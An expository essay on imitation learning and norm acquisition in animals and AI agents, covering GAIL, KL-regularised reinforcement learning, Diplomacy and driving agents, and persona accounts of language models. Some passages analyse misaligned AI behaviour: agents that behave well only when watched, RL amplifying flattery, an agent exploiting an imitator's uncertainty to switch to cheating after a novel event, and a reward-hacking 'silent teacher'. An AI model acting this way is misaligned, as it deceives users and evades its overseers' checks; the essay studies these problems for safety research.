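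The size of the neurons' response depended on what the bird expected. Simons Foundation's *How Practice Makes Perfect* (2017) explains that the researchers distorted one syllable 50% of the time and another only 20% of the time. The neurons responded more strongly to a clean rendition of the syllable that was distorted more often. Suppose a clean syllable counts as 1 and a distorted one as 0. The bird then expects 0.5 for the first syllable and 0.8 for the second, so a clean rendition exceeds expectations by 0.5 for the first and 0.2 for the second. This is the same calculation as r − Q(c) in Najar's task, with song quality in place of points.

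Comparing each attempt with recent ones lets a beginner get a positive signal for a slight improvement, even if his song is still far from his tutor's. The signal also seems to change what birds sing. In experiments described by Kasdin and colleagues, researchers artificially activated these dopamine connections whenever a bird sang a syllable at a high pitch, and the bird began to sing it higher.

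The birds in Gadagkar's recordings were adults that already knew their songs, so the results show more directly how a bird maintains a song than how it first copies one. An adult might be comparing what it hears with its own usual song instead of its memory of the tutor's.

Young zebra finches copy the song of a live tutor they interact with, but fail to copy a song from a loudspeaker. *Fluorescent Biosensors for Neurotransmission and Neuromodulation* describes how Tanaka and colleagues (2018) looked for the difference in the brain. Dopamine reached a song area called HVC when a live tutor sang, but not when a speaker played a song, even a recording of the bird's own recent tutor. When the researchers used light to stimulate the dopamine pathway to HVC while a speaker played, the young birds did learn the song. Drugs that block dopamine reduced the effect.

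The dopamine in this experiment came mostly from a different part of the brain than the one where Gadagkar's team recorded neurons. But according to *Integrative neural mechanisms for social communication of learned vocal behavior*, both parts connect to the same song areas, so it may be too simple to say that one is for choosing the song and the other for judging the practice. Noradrenaline is also involved. *Song preferences predict the quality of vocal learning in zebra finches* cites evidence that the brain's source of noradrenaline becomes more active during live tutoring, and that blocking its signals interferes with learning. *Neural circuit for social authentication in song learning* interprets this circuit as the bird's way of checking that he is listening to a real tutor.

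These findings support Byrnes's view that copying depends on reward, at least in one species and for one kind of behaviour. They also suggest a design for an artificial agent in which one signal marks whose conduct to remember and another rewards the agent for matching that conduct more closely.

A penalty for norm-breaking works only when someone detects the breach. An agent that wants to act like an honest person would observe its own behavior, so it could notice its lapses even when nobody else did, much as a finch learning a song hears its own wrong notes. But the finch has heard the whole song it is copying, whereas the agent has seen the honest person only while that person was being watched, if only by the agent itself. It has no example of what the person does with a found wallet when alone.

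The agent would also need to compare its own conduct with someone else's, which is harder than comparing two songs. In *Imitation learning based on an intrinsic motivation mechanism for efficient coding*, Triesch (2013) proposes a general way to do this. The learner watches a tutor and builds a compact internal description of what the tutor's behaviour looks or sounds like. Later, the better that description fits what the learner perceives of its own behaviour, the larger the internal reward it receives. Triesch's proposal was a hypothesis about how imitation develops, but machine-learning researchers have since built something similar.

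### A reward for passing as the expert

The simplest way to make a program copy an expert is behavioural cloning. Programmers record which action the expert took in each situation and train a network to predict it. But a small mistake can take the program into a situation the expert never faced, where it has no example to follow and makes a bigger mistake.

Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, instead reward an agent when a second network can't tell it from the expert. This network, the classifier, looks at a situation s and an action a and outputs a number D(s,a) between 0 and 1. A number near 1 means the action probably came from the agent, and a number near 0 that it probably came from the expert. The two networks compete over the quantity

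E_agent[log D(s,a)] + E_expert[log(1 − D(s,a))] − λH

where E_agent and E_expert are averages over what the agent and the expert do, with later steps counting for less. The classifier tries to make this quantity as large as possible and the agent tries to make it as small as possible. H measures how varied the agent's actions are, and λ sets how much variety counts. Ho and Ermon set λ to zero in most of their experiments. The agent then has this reward:

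r(s,a) = −log D(s,a)

The agent earns a reward of 0.11 for an action that the classifier labels as the agent's (D = 0.9) and 2.30 for one that it labels as the expert's (D = 0.1).

In each round of training, the agent acts in its environment. The classifier then learns from these actions and the expert's recorded ones, and a reinforcement learning algorithm changes the agent's policy a little to earn more of the new reward. As the agent improves, the classifier has to find subtler differences between the agent's actions and the expert's. If it ends up giving 0.5 to every action, they all earn the same reward and the agent can't learn anything more from the classifier.

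Because this is reinforcement learning, the agent learns to account for where its actions lead. If it drifts into a situation that the expert never gets into, the classifier can easily tell it apart from the expert, so the agent learns to steer back. Ho and Ermon tested the method on nine simulated control tasks. On the hardest, making a humanoid figure move, the method matched the expert however few recordings it had, while behavioural cloning never got above 60% of the expert's performance. Cloning did better on a simple reaching task.

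The agent copies the expert's faults along with the skills. Suppose a mostly honest stallholder lies in 10% of her dealings and her apprentice, an agent of this kind, lies in 30%. For each action, the best possible classifier outputs the apprentice's share of the cases. For a lie, this is 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.1) = 0.75, which gives the apprentice a reward of 0.29. Telling the truth gives a reward of 0.83, so the apprentice learns to lie less. But if the apprentice lies in only 5% of its dealings, the reward is 1.10 for a lie and 0.67 for the truth, so it learns to lie more.

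An agent trained against a classifier may also pick up habits that don't matter, just as the formal agent would copy an honest seller's hat, because the classifier can use any of those habits to tell the agent from the person it imitates. The designers could hide hats from the classifier, but only if they already knew which habits were irrelevant.

Another problem is that the reward, −log D, is positive for every action, so an agent whose task ends when the job is done can earn more by taking longer, unless its designers correct for this.

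The method also requires a lot of practice. Ho and Ermon's agents needed about as much as the experts had needed to learn the tasks from an ordinary reward. A follow-up paper, *Sample-Efficient Imitation Learning via Generative Adversarial Nets* (2018), aims to reduce this amount. The original classifier also needs to know exactly what action the expert took, as a robot's log might record it, but an agent watching people sees only how things change from one moment to the next. *A Survey of Imitation Learning Methods, Environments and Metrics* (2024) calls Ho and Ermon's work perhaps one of the most influential in its field and reports that Torabi and colleagues adapted the approach to learn from such changes alone.

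### Copying as a way to earn something else

An agent that gets no reward for copying others might still learn to do it if copying helped it earn some other reward, as with the apple in the cabinet. Ndousse, Eck and colleagues (*Emergent Social Learning via Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, 2020) found that ordinary agents usually don't learn to copy, even when an expert is in full view.

They explain why with an agent that must pick up a key and open a door to reach a goal. It receives a reward only at the goal. A common way of training a policy changes it in proportion to

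Σ ∇log π(a|s) · R

where the sum runs over the steps of an episode, π(a|s) is the probability the policy gives to the action taken, ∇ stands for the change in the network that would make this action more likely, and R is the return that followed. Suppose the agent sees an expert open the door but doesn't reach the goal itself. Every R in that episode is 0, so the whole sum is 0, and the agent learns nothing from the most useful thing it saw. A value function doesn't solve this. If the agent has never earned anything, it estimates every situation as worth 0, including the one with the open door.

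Ndousse and colleagues gave the agent a second task, which was to predict what it would see next. The training penalty is the average difference between the next view, s′, and the predicted one, ŝ′:

J = average of |s′ − ŝ′|

The agent is penalized for wrongly predicting what it will see next, so a door that opens unexpectedly produces an error even when the agent earns no reward. Reducing that error changes a part of the network that the policy also uses. To predict a view with another agent in it, the network has to represent what that agent is about to do. The penalty therefore lets the agent learn about the expert before doing so has earned it any reward, but it doesn't make the agent copy anyone.

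The team tested this in Goal Cycle, a small grid world in which agents must visit three goal tiles in a hidden order that changes from one episode to the next. The first tile always earns 1. After that, a correct tile earns 1 and a wrong one loses 1.5. An agent has an even chance of guessing the second tile correctly, so the guess loses 0.25 on average. An agent that worked out the order could keep earning reward for the rest of the episode, but agents that trained alone learned to visit one tile and stop, as did agents that trained beside experts without the prediction task.

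In most runs with the prediction task, the agents outperformed the experts. They waited while an expert tried out the tiles and took the penalties for its mistakes, then followed it once it had found the order. Ndousse and colleagues also made the experts easy to recognise. Each agent turned from red to blue as it earned rewards and went back to red after a mistake, which gave it an artificial form of prestige. Sellers in a market have no such visible sign of whether they are honest.

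Agents learned to rely on others only because wrong tiles carried a penalty. When the team removed the penalty, the agents solved the task on their own. Those that learned to follow could use the skill in new places. In a maze with an unfamiliar expert, they did better than agents trained by behavioural cloning, which had learned to copy the old experts' actions but not how to learn from a new expert.

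However, once the followers were used to having experts around, they stopped exploring when left alone. Ndousse's team corrected this by having the agents train alone in three-quarters of the later episodes. The resulting agent could follow an expert when one was present, and it did better alone than agents that had only trained alone.

### Remembering the expert after it has gone

Even this agent took a long period of training to learn to work alone, whereas a person can watch a neighbour do something once and do it herself the same afternoon. In *Learning few-shot imitation as cultural transmission*, Bhoopchand, Brownfield and colleagues (2023) trained agents to learn this quickly from watching others in GoalCycle3D, a three-dimensional version of the same game with hills and obstacles. With five goals, there are 24 possible orders and two of them, a cycle and its reverse, are rewarded,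 so an agent that guesses has a 1 in 12 chance of picking a rewarded order.

The researchers measured how much an agent had learned from an expert by comparing the agent's scores in three kinds of episode. A_full is the agent's score when the expert stays throughout, A_half is its score when the expert leaves halfway, and A_solo is its score when there is no expert. E is the expert's score.

CT = ½(A_full − A_solo)/E + ½(A_half − A_solo)/E

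Suppose the expert scores 10. An agent that can only follow scores 10, 5 and 0 in the three cases, so its result is 0.5 + 0.25 = 0.75. An agent that follows and then remembers scores 10, 10 and 0, so its result is 1. For an agent that solves the task by itself, the result is 0 however good it is, because it scores the same in all three cases.

Bhoopchand and colleagues found that agents needed several ingredients to learn this skill, and removed them in turn to see what each contributed:

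- **An expert.** A scripted program demonstrated the correct order. Agents that trained without it learned to avoid the goals altogether, since guessing usually cost them points.
- **Memory.** Part of the network carried information from one moment to the next. Without it, the agent couldn't connect what it saw now with what the expert had done earlier, and scored nothing.
- **An attention task.** During training, the agent had to predict where the other player was. Without this task, it treated the expert as background noise and scored nothing. It did not need the expert's true position once training was over.
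- **Expert dropout.** The expert disappeared and reappeared at random during training. Agents whose expert was always present learned to follow but not to remember, and their scores collapsed when it left.
- **Worlds of increasing difficulty.** The training program made the terrain and the games more varied as the agent got better at learning from the expert, and made them easier if it fell behind. Agents that trained on difficult worlds from the start, or on a fixed mixture, did much worse in complex ones.

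With all of these, agents kept performing well for some time after the expert left, including when the expert was a replay of a human player. The evidence from human players is limited because all the recordings came from one member of the team. It is also unclear whether the agents remembered the order of the goals or just the route between them, since the goals did not move.

In a simple version of the game, where the difficulty did not increase, the agent learned in distinct stages. It first wandered, then learned to follow the expert, and then to remember what it had seen. Finally it learned to find the right order of goals by experimenting, and its score kept rising while its CT fell back towards 0. It outscored the expert, which wasted time by going through the centre of each goal when touching the edge was enough. Agents that trained without an expert never learned to experiment in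 this way.

So an agent can learn to imitate without being rewarded for matching. Bhoopchand and colleagues take this as support for the idea that imitation is a cognitive gadget. The result shows that a learner can acquire the ability from rewards for its own success, but only with an attention task that its designers chose. The researchers compare this task to human infants' inborn tendency to look at moving creatures, but they don't claim that their method directly models how children learn.

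The trained agents also copied mistakes. When the expert demonstrated a wrong order, the agent followed it, lost points, and kept repeating it after the expert had left. In training it had met only near-perfect experts, so it had never needed to stop copying one. The CoinRun agents failed in a similar way when they ran to the right because the coin had always been there. Bhoopchand and colleagues suggest training with a mixture of experts, some unreliable or pursuing different goals, so that the agent learns when not to copy.

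Expert dropout may not teach an agent to behave well when nobody is watching. In this game, the correct order earned points whether or not the expert was there, but an agent that had to give something up to return wallets would not have that reason to continue. If keeping a wallet earned more whenever its owner and the expert were both away, the same training would teach the agent to keep wallets when alone and return them otherwise.

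### Matching, profiting and being like someone

An apprentice trained by any of these methods might behave just like the honest stallholder while she is at the stall. Differences would appear once the apprentice had something to lose by being honest, or once it met a situation it had never seen her handle.

Ho and Ermon's apprentice would want, in the sense used earlier, to match her recorded behaviour. It would pass up a profitable lie as long as the classifier could recognise the lie as something she wouldn't do. If she started cheating and the designers added new recordings, it would learn to cheat just as often. In a situation unlike any in the recordings, its reward would depend on whatever the classifier happened to output.

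An apprentice of the kind that Ndousse or Bhoopchand trained would want takings like the stallholder's. It would copy her only until it found a better way to earn, as Bhoopchand's agent did when it overtook the expert. This is a good way to learn a trade, but using it to learn norms brings back the original problem, because an undetected lie earns more than honesty.

Value shaping comes closer to making honesty attractive in itself. If the apprentice sees the stallholder tell a customer about a crack in a jug, pointing out cracks becomes more valuable to it, and stays so after she has gone home. But the apprentice's own rewards can weaken or reverse this effect. In the example with the symbols, one demonstration raised Q(A) from 0 to 0.3. If the learner then chose A and lost a point, with a learning rate of 0.3, Q(A) would fall to −0.09. The apprentice would need regular demonstrations, or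 some other reward for honesty, to keep pointing out cracks when doing so loses it money.

An admiring child might want to be like the stallholder in a way that none of these apprentices does. She would try to work out what the stallholder cares about, come to care about it too, and apply it to a lost wallet, even though wallets had never come up at the stall. She would infer the stallholder's aims, as in model-based imitation, and those aims would then gain value for her, as in value shaping, so she would combine two of the processes that Najar and colleagues treated as rivals. The children who began to work for plastic discs may have done something like this on a small scale.

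Byrnes's skateboarding example has the same structure, since the child adopts whatever the admired children want to do. An agent built this way could make a reasonable guess about what an honest person does when alone, even though it could never have watched someone who was alone. But if it wrongly concluded that the stallholder pointed out cracks only to protect her reputation, it would learn to care about reputation.

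## Keeping an agent's behaviour close to human behaviour

An agent that misreads the motives of the people it imitates will learn to pursue the wrong goal. Designers can avoid this by predicting behaviour instead of inferring motives. They train one network to predict what people do, then train an agent by reward as usual but penalise it for acting differently from the prediction. The agent still looks for ways to get more reward, but the penalty discourages it from departing from human behaviour.

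The training program calculates this penalty from the probabilities the agent gives to its actions, so unlike a fine for lying, it doesn't depend on anyone catching the agent. The penalty for breaking a rule is therefore no smaller in an empty street than in a crowded one, unless people behave differently when the street is empty.

### Measuring the difference

Programmers usually train the predicting network by behavioural cloning, on recordings of what people did. In a given situation, let τ(a) be the probability that a person would take action a, and π(a) the probability that the agent would. The usual measure of how far apart they are is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence:

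KL(π‖τ) = Σ π(a) ln[π(a) / τ(a)]

Each action has a ratio, which is the agent's probability of taking it divided by a human's. The divergence is the average of the natural logarithms of these ratios, weighted by how often the agent takes each action. It measures how much evidence each action gives an observer, on average, that they are watching the agent and not a person.

Suppose people choose A 90% of the time and B 10%. An agent that chooses them at the same rates has a divergence of 0. One that chooses each half the time has a divergence of 0.51, and one that always chooses B has a divergence of 2.30. If people never chose B, an agent that sometimes did would have an infinite divergence.

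Swapping π and τ gives KL(τ‖π), which averages over what people do and so mainly penalises an agent for not doing things that people do. If people never choose B and the agent chooses it half the time, KL(τ‖π) is only 0.69. KL(π‖τ) is therefore the safer choice for a rule against doing B.

### How far reward can pull an agent away

The agent's training now aims for the highest value of

Σ π(a)Q(a) − λ KL(π‖τ)

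where Q(a) is the estimated value of action a and λ is the strength of the pull towards human behaviour. At the best policy, shifting a little probability from one action to another can't improve the total. Adding probability to action a gains Q(a) and raises the penalty by λ(ln[π(a)/τ(a)] + 1). The 1 cancels, because the same amount of probability has to come off some other action. So the quantity

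Q(a) − λ ln[π(a) / τ(a)]

must be the same number for every action the agent might take. Solving for π(a) gives

π(a) ∝ τ(a) · exp(Q(a) / λ)

The sign ∝ means "proportional to", so one calculates the right-hand side for each action, then scales the results to add up to 1.

Suppose people choose A 90% of the time and B 10% of the time, and that A is worth 0 and B is worth 1. At λ = 1, B has a weight of 0.1 × e = 0.27 and A has a weight of 0.9, so the agent picks B about 23% of the time. At λ = 0.2, B's weight rises to 0.1 × e⁵ = 14.8, and the agent picks it about 94% of the time. The lower λ weakens the pull toward human behaviour enough for B's higher reward to outweigh people's preference for A.

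An agent kept close to human behaviour is guaranteed to avoid only the actions that people never take, and people do occasionally break norms. If one person in a thousand would commit some fraud, and the fraud earns 1 more reward than honesty, an agent with λ = 0.1 will commit it 96% of the time.

### Chess, Go and Diplomacy

Researchers at first penalised departures from human behaviour mainly to help agents explore and learn from less experience. Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, wanted game-playing programs that were strong but still played like people. They started with networks that imitated human players and added a search that looks ahead for good moves without straying far from the imitation. In chess, the search raised the share of fairly strong players' moves that the program predicted from 53.2% to 54.3%. In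 Go, the figure rose from 57.8% to 58.5%. These gains are small, and they probably arose because good players also think ahead. With the search, the programs also won more than 85% of their games against the imitating network alone.

In Diplomacy, seven players compete for territory on a map of Europe. Only one can win, but players can hardly succeed without allies. In the version that researchers mostly use, players can't talk, so they signal their intentions through their moves. Programs that learn only by playing against copies of themselves develop habits that mean nothing to people. One such program predicted just 29.1% of human orders. Another, which started from human play and then trained on reward, predicted 37.8%, so starting from human play evidently wasn't enough to keep its behaviour close to people's. Jacob and colleagues built a program with a penalty, weighted by λ, for departing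 from imitated human play. With λ = 0.1, it predicted people as well as pure imitation did and scored 1.4 times as much.

Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022) extended the penalty to training in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*. They entered their agent, Diplodocus, in a tournament of 200 games with 62 people. Each game had one program and six humans, so an equal share of the points was about 14%. Two versions of Diplodocus averaged 27% and 26%, and ranked first and third among participants who played at least five games. A program trained without human data averaged 13%. The margins of error are too wide to show that Diplodocus beats the best humans, but three expert players who reviewed the games all named one of its versions as the program they would most like to cooperate with.

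Diplodocus's own moves were only weakly pulled towards human play. When planning, it modelled the other players with values of λ from 0.0001 to 0.1, and after the opening turn it used the lowest of these values to choose its moves. It did well among people largely because it predicted that they would behave like people, a skill an agent needs as much for deceiving people as for cooperating with them.

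### Learning which side of the road to drive on

An agent may need only a little data if it just has to find out which of several workable customs a group follows. Lerer and Peysakhovich (2018), in *Learning Existing Social Conventions via Observationally Augmented Self-Play*, trained ten agents to cross a grid without colliding. In some runs all the agents learned to drive on the left, and in others on the right. An agent that had learned to drive on one side did badly among agents that drove on the other.

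The researchers then gave a new agent a few observations of the group it was going to join. They added to its training objective

λ Σ ln π(a|s)

where the sum runs over the observed situations and actions. This term grows as the agent gives more probability to what the group did, which amounts to reducing KL(τ‖π). Twenty observations, two for each driver, were enough for the agent to learn the right side. They were far too few for behavioural cloning to teach it to drive. It learned to drive from reward, and the observations only had to settle left or right.

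In another test, a speaker used one of 20 symbols to tell a listener which of three landmarks to go to. There were 6,840 possible languages (20 × 19 × 18), and pairs that trained separately couldn't understand each other. A newcomer could again learn the group's language from a modest number of observations.

The third test was a hunting game. Stepping on a plant earned an agent a reward of 1, while stepping on a stag earned both agents 5, but only if they did it together. Agents that learned from reward alone did not learn to hunt together in any run, because an agent gets no reward for hunting while its partner is still gathering plants. New agents given observations of a pair that hunted often learned to hunt too.

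The groups in these tests were other programs that Lerer and Peysakhovich had trained for the purpose. More importantly, nobody gained by breaking the custom. Once everyone else drives on the left, driving on the left is also each driver's best choice. Following a norm in Bicchieri's sense means giving something up, and twenty observations might do little to stop an agent that always stands to gain by breaking it.

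### Half an hour of human driving

Cornelisse and Vinitsky (2024), in *Human-compatible driving partners through data-regularized self-play reinforcement learning*, applied the penalty, in the form KL(τ‖π), to recorded traffic. Their simulated cars earned a reward of 1 for reaching a destination and nothing for anything else, including keeping a safe distance or obeying road rules. The human data came from 200 nine-second scenes, half an hour in all.

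The researchers tested the agents in 10,000 new scenes, either among copies of themselves or among cars that replayed what human drivers had done:

| Training | Reached goal among copies | Reached goal among recorded drivers | Hit another car among recorded drivers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 49.2% | 44.0% | 14.4% |
| Reward only | 85.7% | 67.4% | 27.3% |
| Reward and human data | 86.7% | 76.3% | 14.7% |

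The human data nearly halved collisions when the agent drove among recorded human drivers, but made little difference when it drove among copies of itself. The recorded cars couldn't brake or swerve for the agent, so some of the remaining collisions might not happen with real drivers. On the training scenes, agents trained with the human data also stayed about 60% closer to the paths people had taken than agents trained on reward alone, and they reached their goals almost as often.

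The recordings contained errors, and replaying the human actions exactly sent cars off the road more than 12% of the time. The agents left the road 2% to 4% of the time on the training scenes. Reward corrected these errors because a car that leaves the road can't reach its goal. It would not correct a human fault that helped a car reach its goal, such as pushing in front of others.

*Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026) scaled this up, combining about 60 years of simulated driving with 30 minutes of human driving, or roughly one minute in a million. Agents trained without the human data could be aggressive and squeeze through narrow gaps, while those trained with it waited for others to pass. The human data also improved coordination with simulated stand-ins for human drivers. A driver who waits and still arrives on time gives up little, even though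 waiting looks courteous.

### Copying people by predicting text

Developers first train a language model to imitate human writing by having it predict each word, or piece of a word, in a vast amount of text from what came before. Suppose 70% of writers continue "I found a wallet and" with "handed it in", and 30% with "kept it". The model's predictions score best if it assigns the two endings probabilities of 70% and 30%, and it will then use them in about those proportions when it writes. This is behavioural cloning with words as the actions, and it is also how language models learn much about social norms.

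Developers then train the model with rewards. The formula for π applies here too, with whole answers in place of actions. If one answer in a hundred flatters the user before this training, and flattery scores 1 more than plain speech, a model with λ = 0.2 will flatter 60% of the time afterwards, so the reward has made a rare human habit common without creating a new behaviour.

*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) names ChatGPT as the most prominent system trained with a KL penalty for departing from its text-predicting version. It also describes an experiment by Gao and colleagues, who trained models on a simplified score while tracking a fuller one. As a model moved further from its starting point, the gains on the fuller score shrank and then turned into losses.

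### The characters in the training text

To predict a line of dialogue, a text predictor has to infer who is speaking, since a judge and a swindler would continue differently. It therefore doesn't imitate one average writer. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) apply this to AI assistants in *The Persona Selection Model*. They propose that a model learns to simulate many characters while learning to predict text, and that later training brings out and refines one of them, the Assistant. They compare the language model to an author or actor, and treat the Assistant that users talk to as one of its characters.

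This would explain some odd behaviour. Anthropic's *The persona selection model* describes how its assistant, Claude, once promised to deliver snacks to staff in person, wearing "a navy blue blazer and a red tie". A human character might well say this, though nobody would reward a program for saying it. Anthropic's *Persona vectors* reports patterns of activity inside a model that control its character traits. As an example of a personality going wrong, it cites xAI's chatbot Grok, which briefly called itself "MechaHitler" and made antisemitic remarks.

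If the account is right, rewarding an answer also affects which character the model plays. Rewarding one comforting lie might strengthen a character who lies for other reasons too. Marks and colleagues recommend adding admirable AI characters to the training text, which makes sense because a model playing an AI can draw on the many fictional AIs that deceive or attack people.

Stories can also describe behaviour that recordings can't capture, such as what an honest person does with a lost wallet when nobody is watching. A novelist's idea of how good people act may be more flattering than the truth, but that could be an advantage for this purpose.

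It is less clear that a model given such stories would resist temptation, because it might learn only how a good AI talks. To test this fairly, researchers could train two models that differ only in whether they were given the stories, then put both in situations where lying would benefit them and is unlikely to be detected.

### Actions that the imitator can't rule out

Everything so far relies on a network that imitates people, and Cohen and colleagues argue that a very capable agent could exploit this network's uncertainty. Suppose a trusted person, τ, never does B, but the uncertain imitator gives B a probability of 1%. The imitator is still a good copy, with KL(τ‖imitator) of 0.01. An agent that matches the imitator exactly receives no penalty, but it does B 1% of the time, so its divergence from the trusted person, KL(agent‖τ), is infinite.

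The problem is worst in new situations. An ideal imitator would consider every possible explanation of the stallholder's conduct and give more weight to simpler ones. One explanation is that she is honest, and another is that she is honest until the town adopts a new currency, then does whatever earns the most money. Ten years of honest trading fit both equally well, so no amount of data from before the change can show which is true. The second explanation gets less weight only because it is more complicated. If it takes 20 more bits to write as a computer program, it gets about a millionth of the weight of the first.

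An agent that earns reward can wait for the new currency and then start cheating. Its early lies incur a large penalty because the imitator assigned them a low probability. But each lie is evidence for the second explanation, so the imitator soon assigns lies a higher probability, and further lies add almost no penalty. The total penalty for switching to cheating is at most 20 bits, or about 14 in the units used above. At λ = 1, the switch benefits the agent once cheating has earned it about 14 more reward than honesty would have.

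Cohen and colleagues prove a general version of this. The penalty for switching to a nearly reward-maximising policy is at most the length of the program needed to specify the reward, the new event and one technical quantity, plus a small constant. This limit does not depend on how the trusted people behaved. More data helps only by making simple new events rarer, and this happens extraordinarily slowly. They compare the problem to that of self-driving cars, which keep encountering unfamiliar road conditions despite enormous datasets.

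They also tested whether a real language model leaves this kind of opening. An agent played a teacher in a written conversation, with the language model Mixtral as the student. The agent was rewarded for how positive each of the student's replies sounded, on a scale from 0 to 1. Mixtral also served as the imitator, and the researchers capped the agent's total divergence from it at 10 or 20 over a whole conversation.

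With divergence capped at 20, the teacher learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, and each empty reply counted as neutral and earned 0.5. Silent turns were so short that many of them fitted into one conversation. Most of the divergence came from the first few silences, after which Mixtral predicted more silence. With a cap of 10, the agent did this only some of the time. A cap of 10 allows behaviour that the imitator would produce about once in 22,000 conversations (e¹⁰). The researchers doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who keeps silent while the student says things like "I didn't want to bother you". Another language model, comparing transcripts, preferred the untrained teacher to the one with a cap of 20 in 89% of cases.

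A silent teacher is very different from an AI that escapes human control, as the team acknowledges. Their theorem concerns an ideal reasoner that nobody can build, and the experiment didn't confirm that the most rewarding behaviour is generally simple. It showed that an agent can take a one-time penalty for adopting a simple, unhuman habit and then keep it. It also suggests that developers should monitor the total divergence over a conversation, since the average per word looks small when the conversation is long.

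Tightening the cap is an obvious response, but it limits what the agent can learn from reward. In a discussion of *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* on the forum LessWrong, readers suggested two others. One was to compare behaviour at several scales, for example by also checking whether a summary of the conversation looks normal. A summary such as "The teacher ignored the student" would stand out. This check might catch silence, but an agent could look for conduct whose summary sounds ordinary.

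Another reader questioned whether an agent should stay close to human behaviour at all, since someone might gladly reward an AI for curing malaria even if it took steps no person would think of. This is a fair objection to a penalty on every action, but norms restrict only some of what an agent does. A chess program can play moves no human would play without wronging anyone. A designer could apply the penalty only to matters such as lying and taking other people's things, provided somebody, or the agent itself, could identify them.

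Cohen and colleagues propose a more cautious imitator. It keeps every reasonably plausible explanation of the human's behaviour and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns. Suppose three explanations put the chance of telling a customer the truth at 95%, 90% and 60%, and the chance of lying at 5%, 10% and 40%. The imitator tells the truth with a probability of 60%, lies with a probability of 5%, and asks a human for help the remaining 35% of the time. If even one plausible explanation gives a decent person no chance of lying in this situation, the agent will not lie.

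An agent that stays close to this imitator stays at least as close to the trusted person, as long as the true explanation is among those the imitator keeps. Requests for help become rarer over time. But nobody yet knows how to build a practical version, and in an emergency there may be no one to ask.

### The average person and the admired one

Even a perfect imitator copies whoever is in the data. In the traffic-light experiment described earlier, 30% of participants jumped the light, so an agent anchored to them would start by jumping it 30% of the time. If jumping earned a reward of 1, the agent would jump 54% of the time at λ = 1 and 98% at λ = 0.2. With the same reward, an agent anchored to an admired person who jumps the light 2% of the time would jump it 5% of the time at λ = 1, but still 75% of the time at λ = 0.2. Choosing a good person to imitate therefore helps little when the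 penalty is very weak.

An average can be better than the individuals in it. Jacob and colleagues discuss Maia, a set of chess programs each trained on players of a certain strength. When the weakest programs mostly play their most likely move, they seem to outperform the players they copy, because averaging removes each player's peculiar mistakes. Something similar could happen with honesty. If an agent imitates stallholders who each lie occasionally, but about different things, the most common answer to any question is the truth. Averaging can't remove a fault they share, so if they all call yesterday's fish fresh, the agent will too.

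Maia also shows that designers can choose whom to imitate by selecting the data. Each Maia program learned from about 10 million games between players whose ratings were public. Admired people have no such ratings, and there are few of them, so an imitator trained only on them would have to guess in many more situations. A reward-seeking agent can exploit those guesses. Training on everyone and then selecting an admirable character, as developers of language models try to do, provides more data, but the imitator still has to infer how that character would act in situations that no text describes.

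## How an agent can learn which norms hold

An agent that copies the sellers in a market where everyone wears a hat will wear one too, whether hats are required or just keep the sun off. It can find out which when somebody turns up bareheaded. If the others scold him, wearing a hat is a social norm, and if nobody minds, it's a habit. An agent can therefore learn things from sanctions that it can't learn from ordinary behaviour. It can also learn from what people give up, because a hungry man who walks past his neighbour's apples is probably following a norm against taking them.

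### Learning from who gets punished

*A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions* (Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues, 2021) describes game-playing agents that learn what their group disapproves of by seeing who punishes whom. The agents live in a grid world and can zap each other with a beam. One zap freezes its target for 25 steps. A second zap within 50 steps takes 10 points from the target and removes it from the game for another 25 steps.

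Whenever one agent has another within range, the game records what the first agent could see and whether it fired. Every agent can read this record. Firing counts as disapproval, and not firing counts as approval. Vinitsky and colleagues compare this to driving, where nearby drivers could honk at you but usually don't.

Each agent uses the record to train its own classifier, a network that looks at a scene c and outputs Ψ(c), the probability that an agent in that position would fire. With z = 1 for a zap and z = 0 for no zap, training reduces

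−z ln Ψ(c) − (1 − z) ln[1 − Ψ(c)]

If the classifier outputs 0.9, this penalty is 0.11 when a zap follows and 2.30 when it doesn't.

Because zaps are rare, the team gave zaps and non-zaps equal total weight, which makes the classifier sensitive to weak patterns. Suppose agents have 500 chances to zap a grey agent and take 50 of them, and 500 chances to zap a red one and take 10. Grey agents then appear in 83% of the zaps and 48% of the non-zaps, so the best possible classifier outputs 0.83 / (0.83 + 0.48), or about 0.64, for grey. It outputs 0.24 for red. Grey therefore counts as disapproved, even though agents take only 10% of their chances to zap grey agents.

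The classifier only makes predictions. To make agents act on them, the team added a second reward to the points from the game:

- +α for zapping someone when Ψ(c) is at least 0.5
- −β for zapping someone when Ψ(c) is below 0.5
- nothing for holding fire

In one game α was 0.2 and β was 0.4. This reward makes an agent join in the group's punishing, which people may do partly to win the approval of those they admire. Agents get no such reward for obeying. They obey because being zapped lowers their reward, so they have no reason to behave well where nobody can tell what they have done. In these games others usually can tell, because an agent's colour shows what it has been doing lately. The researchers compare this to a child who has stolen a cookie and still has chocolate all over his face.

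### Berries and pollution

In the game Allelopathic Harvest, 16 agents share 384 sites where red, green or blue berries grow. Each colour grows faster the more of it there is, so a field of one colour yields three times as many berries as an even mixture. Half the agents get a reward of 2 for a red berry and 1 for any other, and the other half have the same preference for green. To get the larger harvest, the agents have to settle on one colour and replant sites with it. Replanting takes time they could spend eating, so each agent has an incentive to leave it to others. An agent takes on the colour it last planted and tends to turn grey after eating, so grey is a fairly good sign of a free rider.

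The other game, a version of Clean Up, has the same structure. Apples grow well only if the agents concentrate on cleaning one of two kinds of pollution, and every agent would rather eat than clean.

The team compared these agents with ones that used the same learning algorithm but had no classifier, over 20 runs of the berry game and 10 of the cleaning game. With the classifier, the leading colour came to cover more than half of the berry sites on average. In both games the group's total reward was higher, even after subtracting the losses from zapping. The number of zaps stayed about the same in the berry game and rose in the cleaning game, so the gain must have come from a change in whom the agents zapped.

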